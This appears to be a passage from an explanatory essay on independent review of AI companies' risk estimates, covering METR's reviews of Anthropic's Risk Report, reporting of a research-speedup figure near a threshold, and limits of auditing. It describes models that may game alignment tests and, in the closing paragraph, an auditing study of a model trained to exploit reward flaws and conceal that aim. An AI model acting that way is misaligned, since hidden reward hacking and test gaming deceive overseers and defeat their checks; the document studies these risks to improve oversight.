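AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they estimate the danger of their own models. A high estimate could oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a model is not a disinterested judge of whether models like it are dangerous.

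METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

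So the reviewers accepted the estimate but not the method behind it. That is useful to know because a method that can't detect a rise in risk will keep producing low estimates as the models become more capable. Anthropic also had little reason to volunteer that judgment.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight", so they had few ways to notice if the report left something out. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments, but a reviewer who knows that the client can block publication may soften criticism without being asked.

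METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had reported a figure close to a boundary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative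 than "less than two".

This isn't clear evidence of gaming. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it shared its doubts with the evaluators. But readers of the public version learned only whether the estimate was above or below the threshold, not how close it was, which was the important fact. An agent's records can mislead in the same way if they list an action as "under the limit" without the figure. An estimate of $490 with a wide margin of error needs more scrutiny than an estimate of $5, although the agent may proceed with either.

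Outside reviewers don't always endorse the conclusion, and a review process is easier to trust when it has withheld approval at least once. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of this kind. METR did not think the report adequately supported that argument.

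Even a willing and independent reviewer needs something to check the estimates against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. The problem is smaller for everyday agents, because a reviewer can count lost files and failed payments and compare the counts with the estimates.

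For a reviewer, access matters as much as independence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. A reviewer who sees only an agent's estimates is in much the same position as the fourth team, so a company that hires a reviewer should hand over the full log of what its agents did and what went wrong afterwards.
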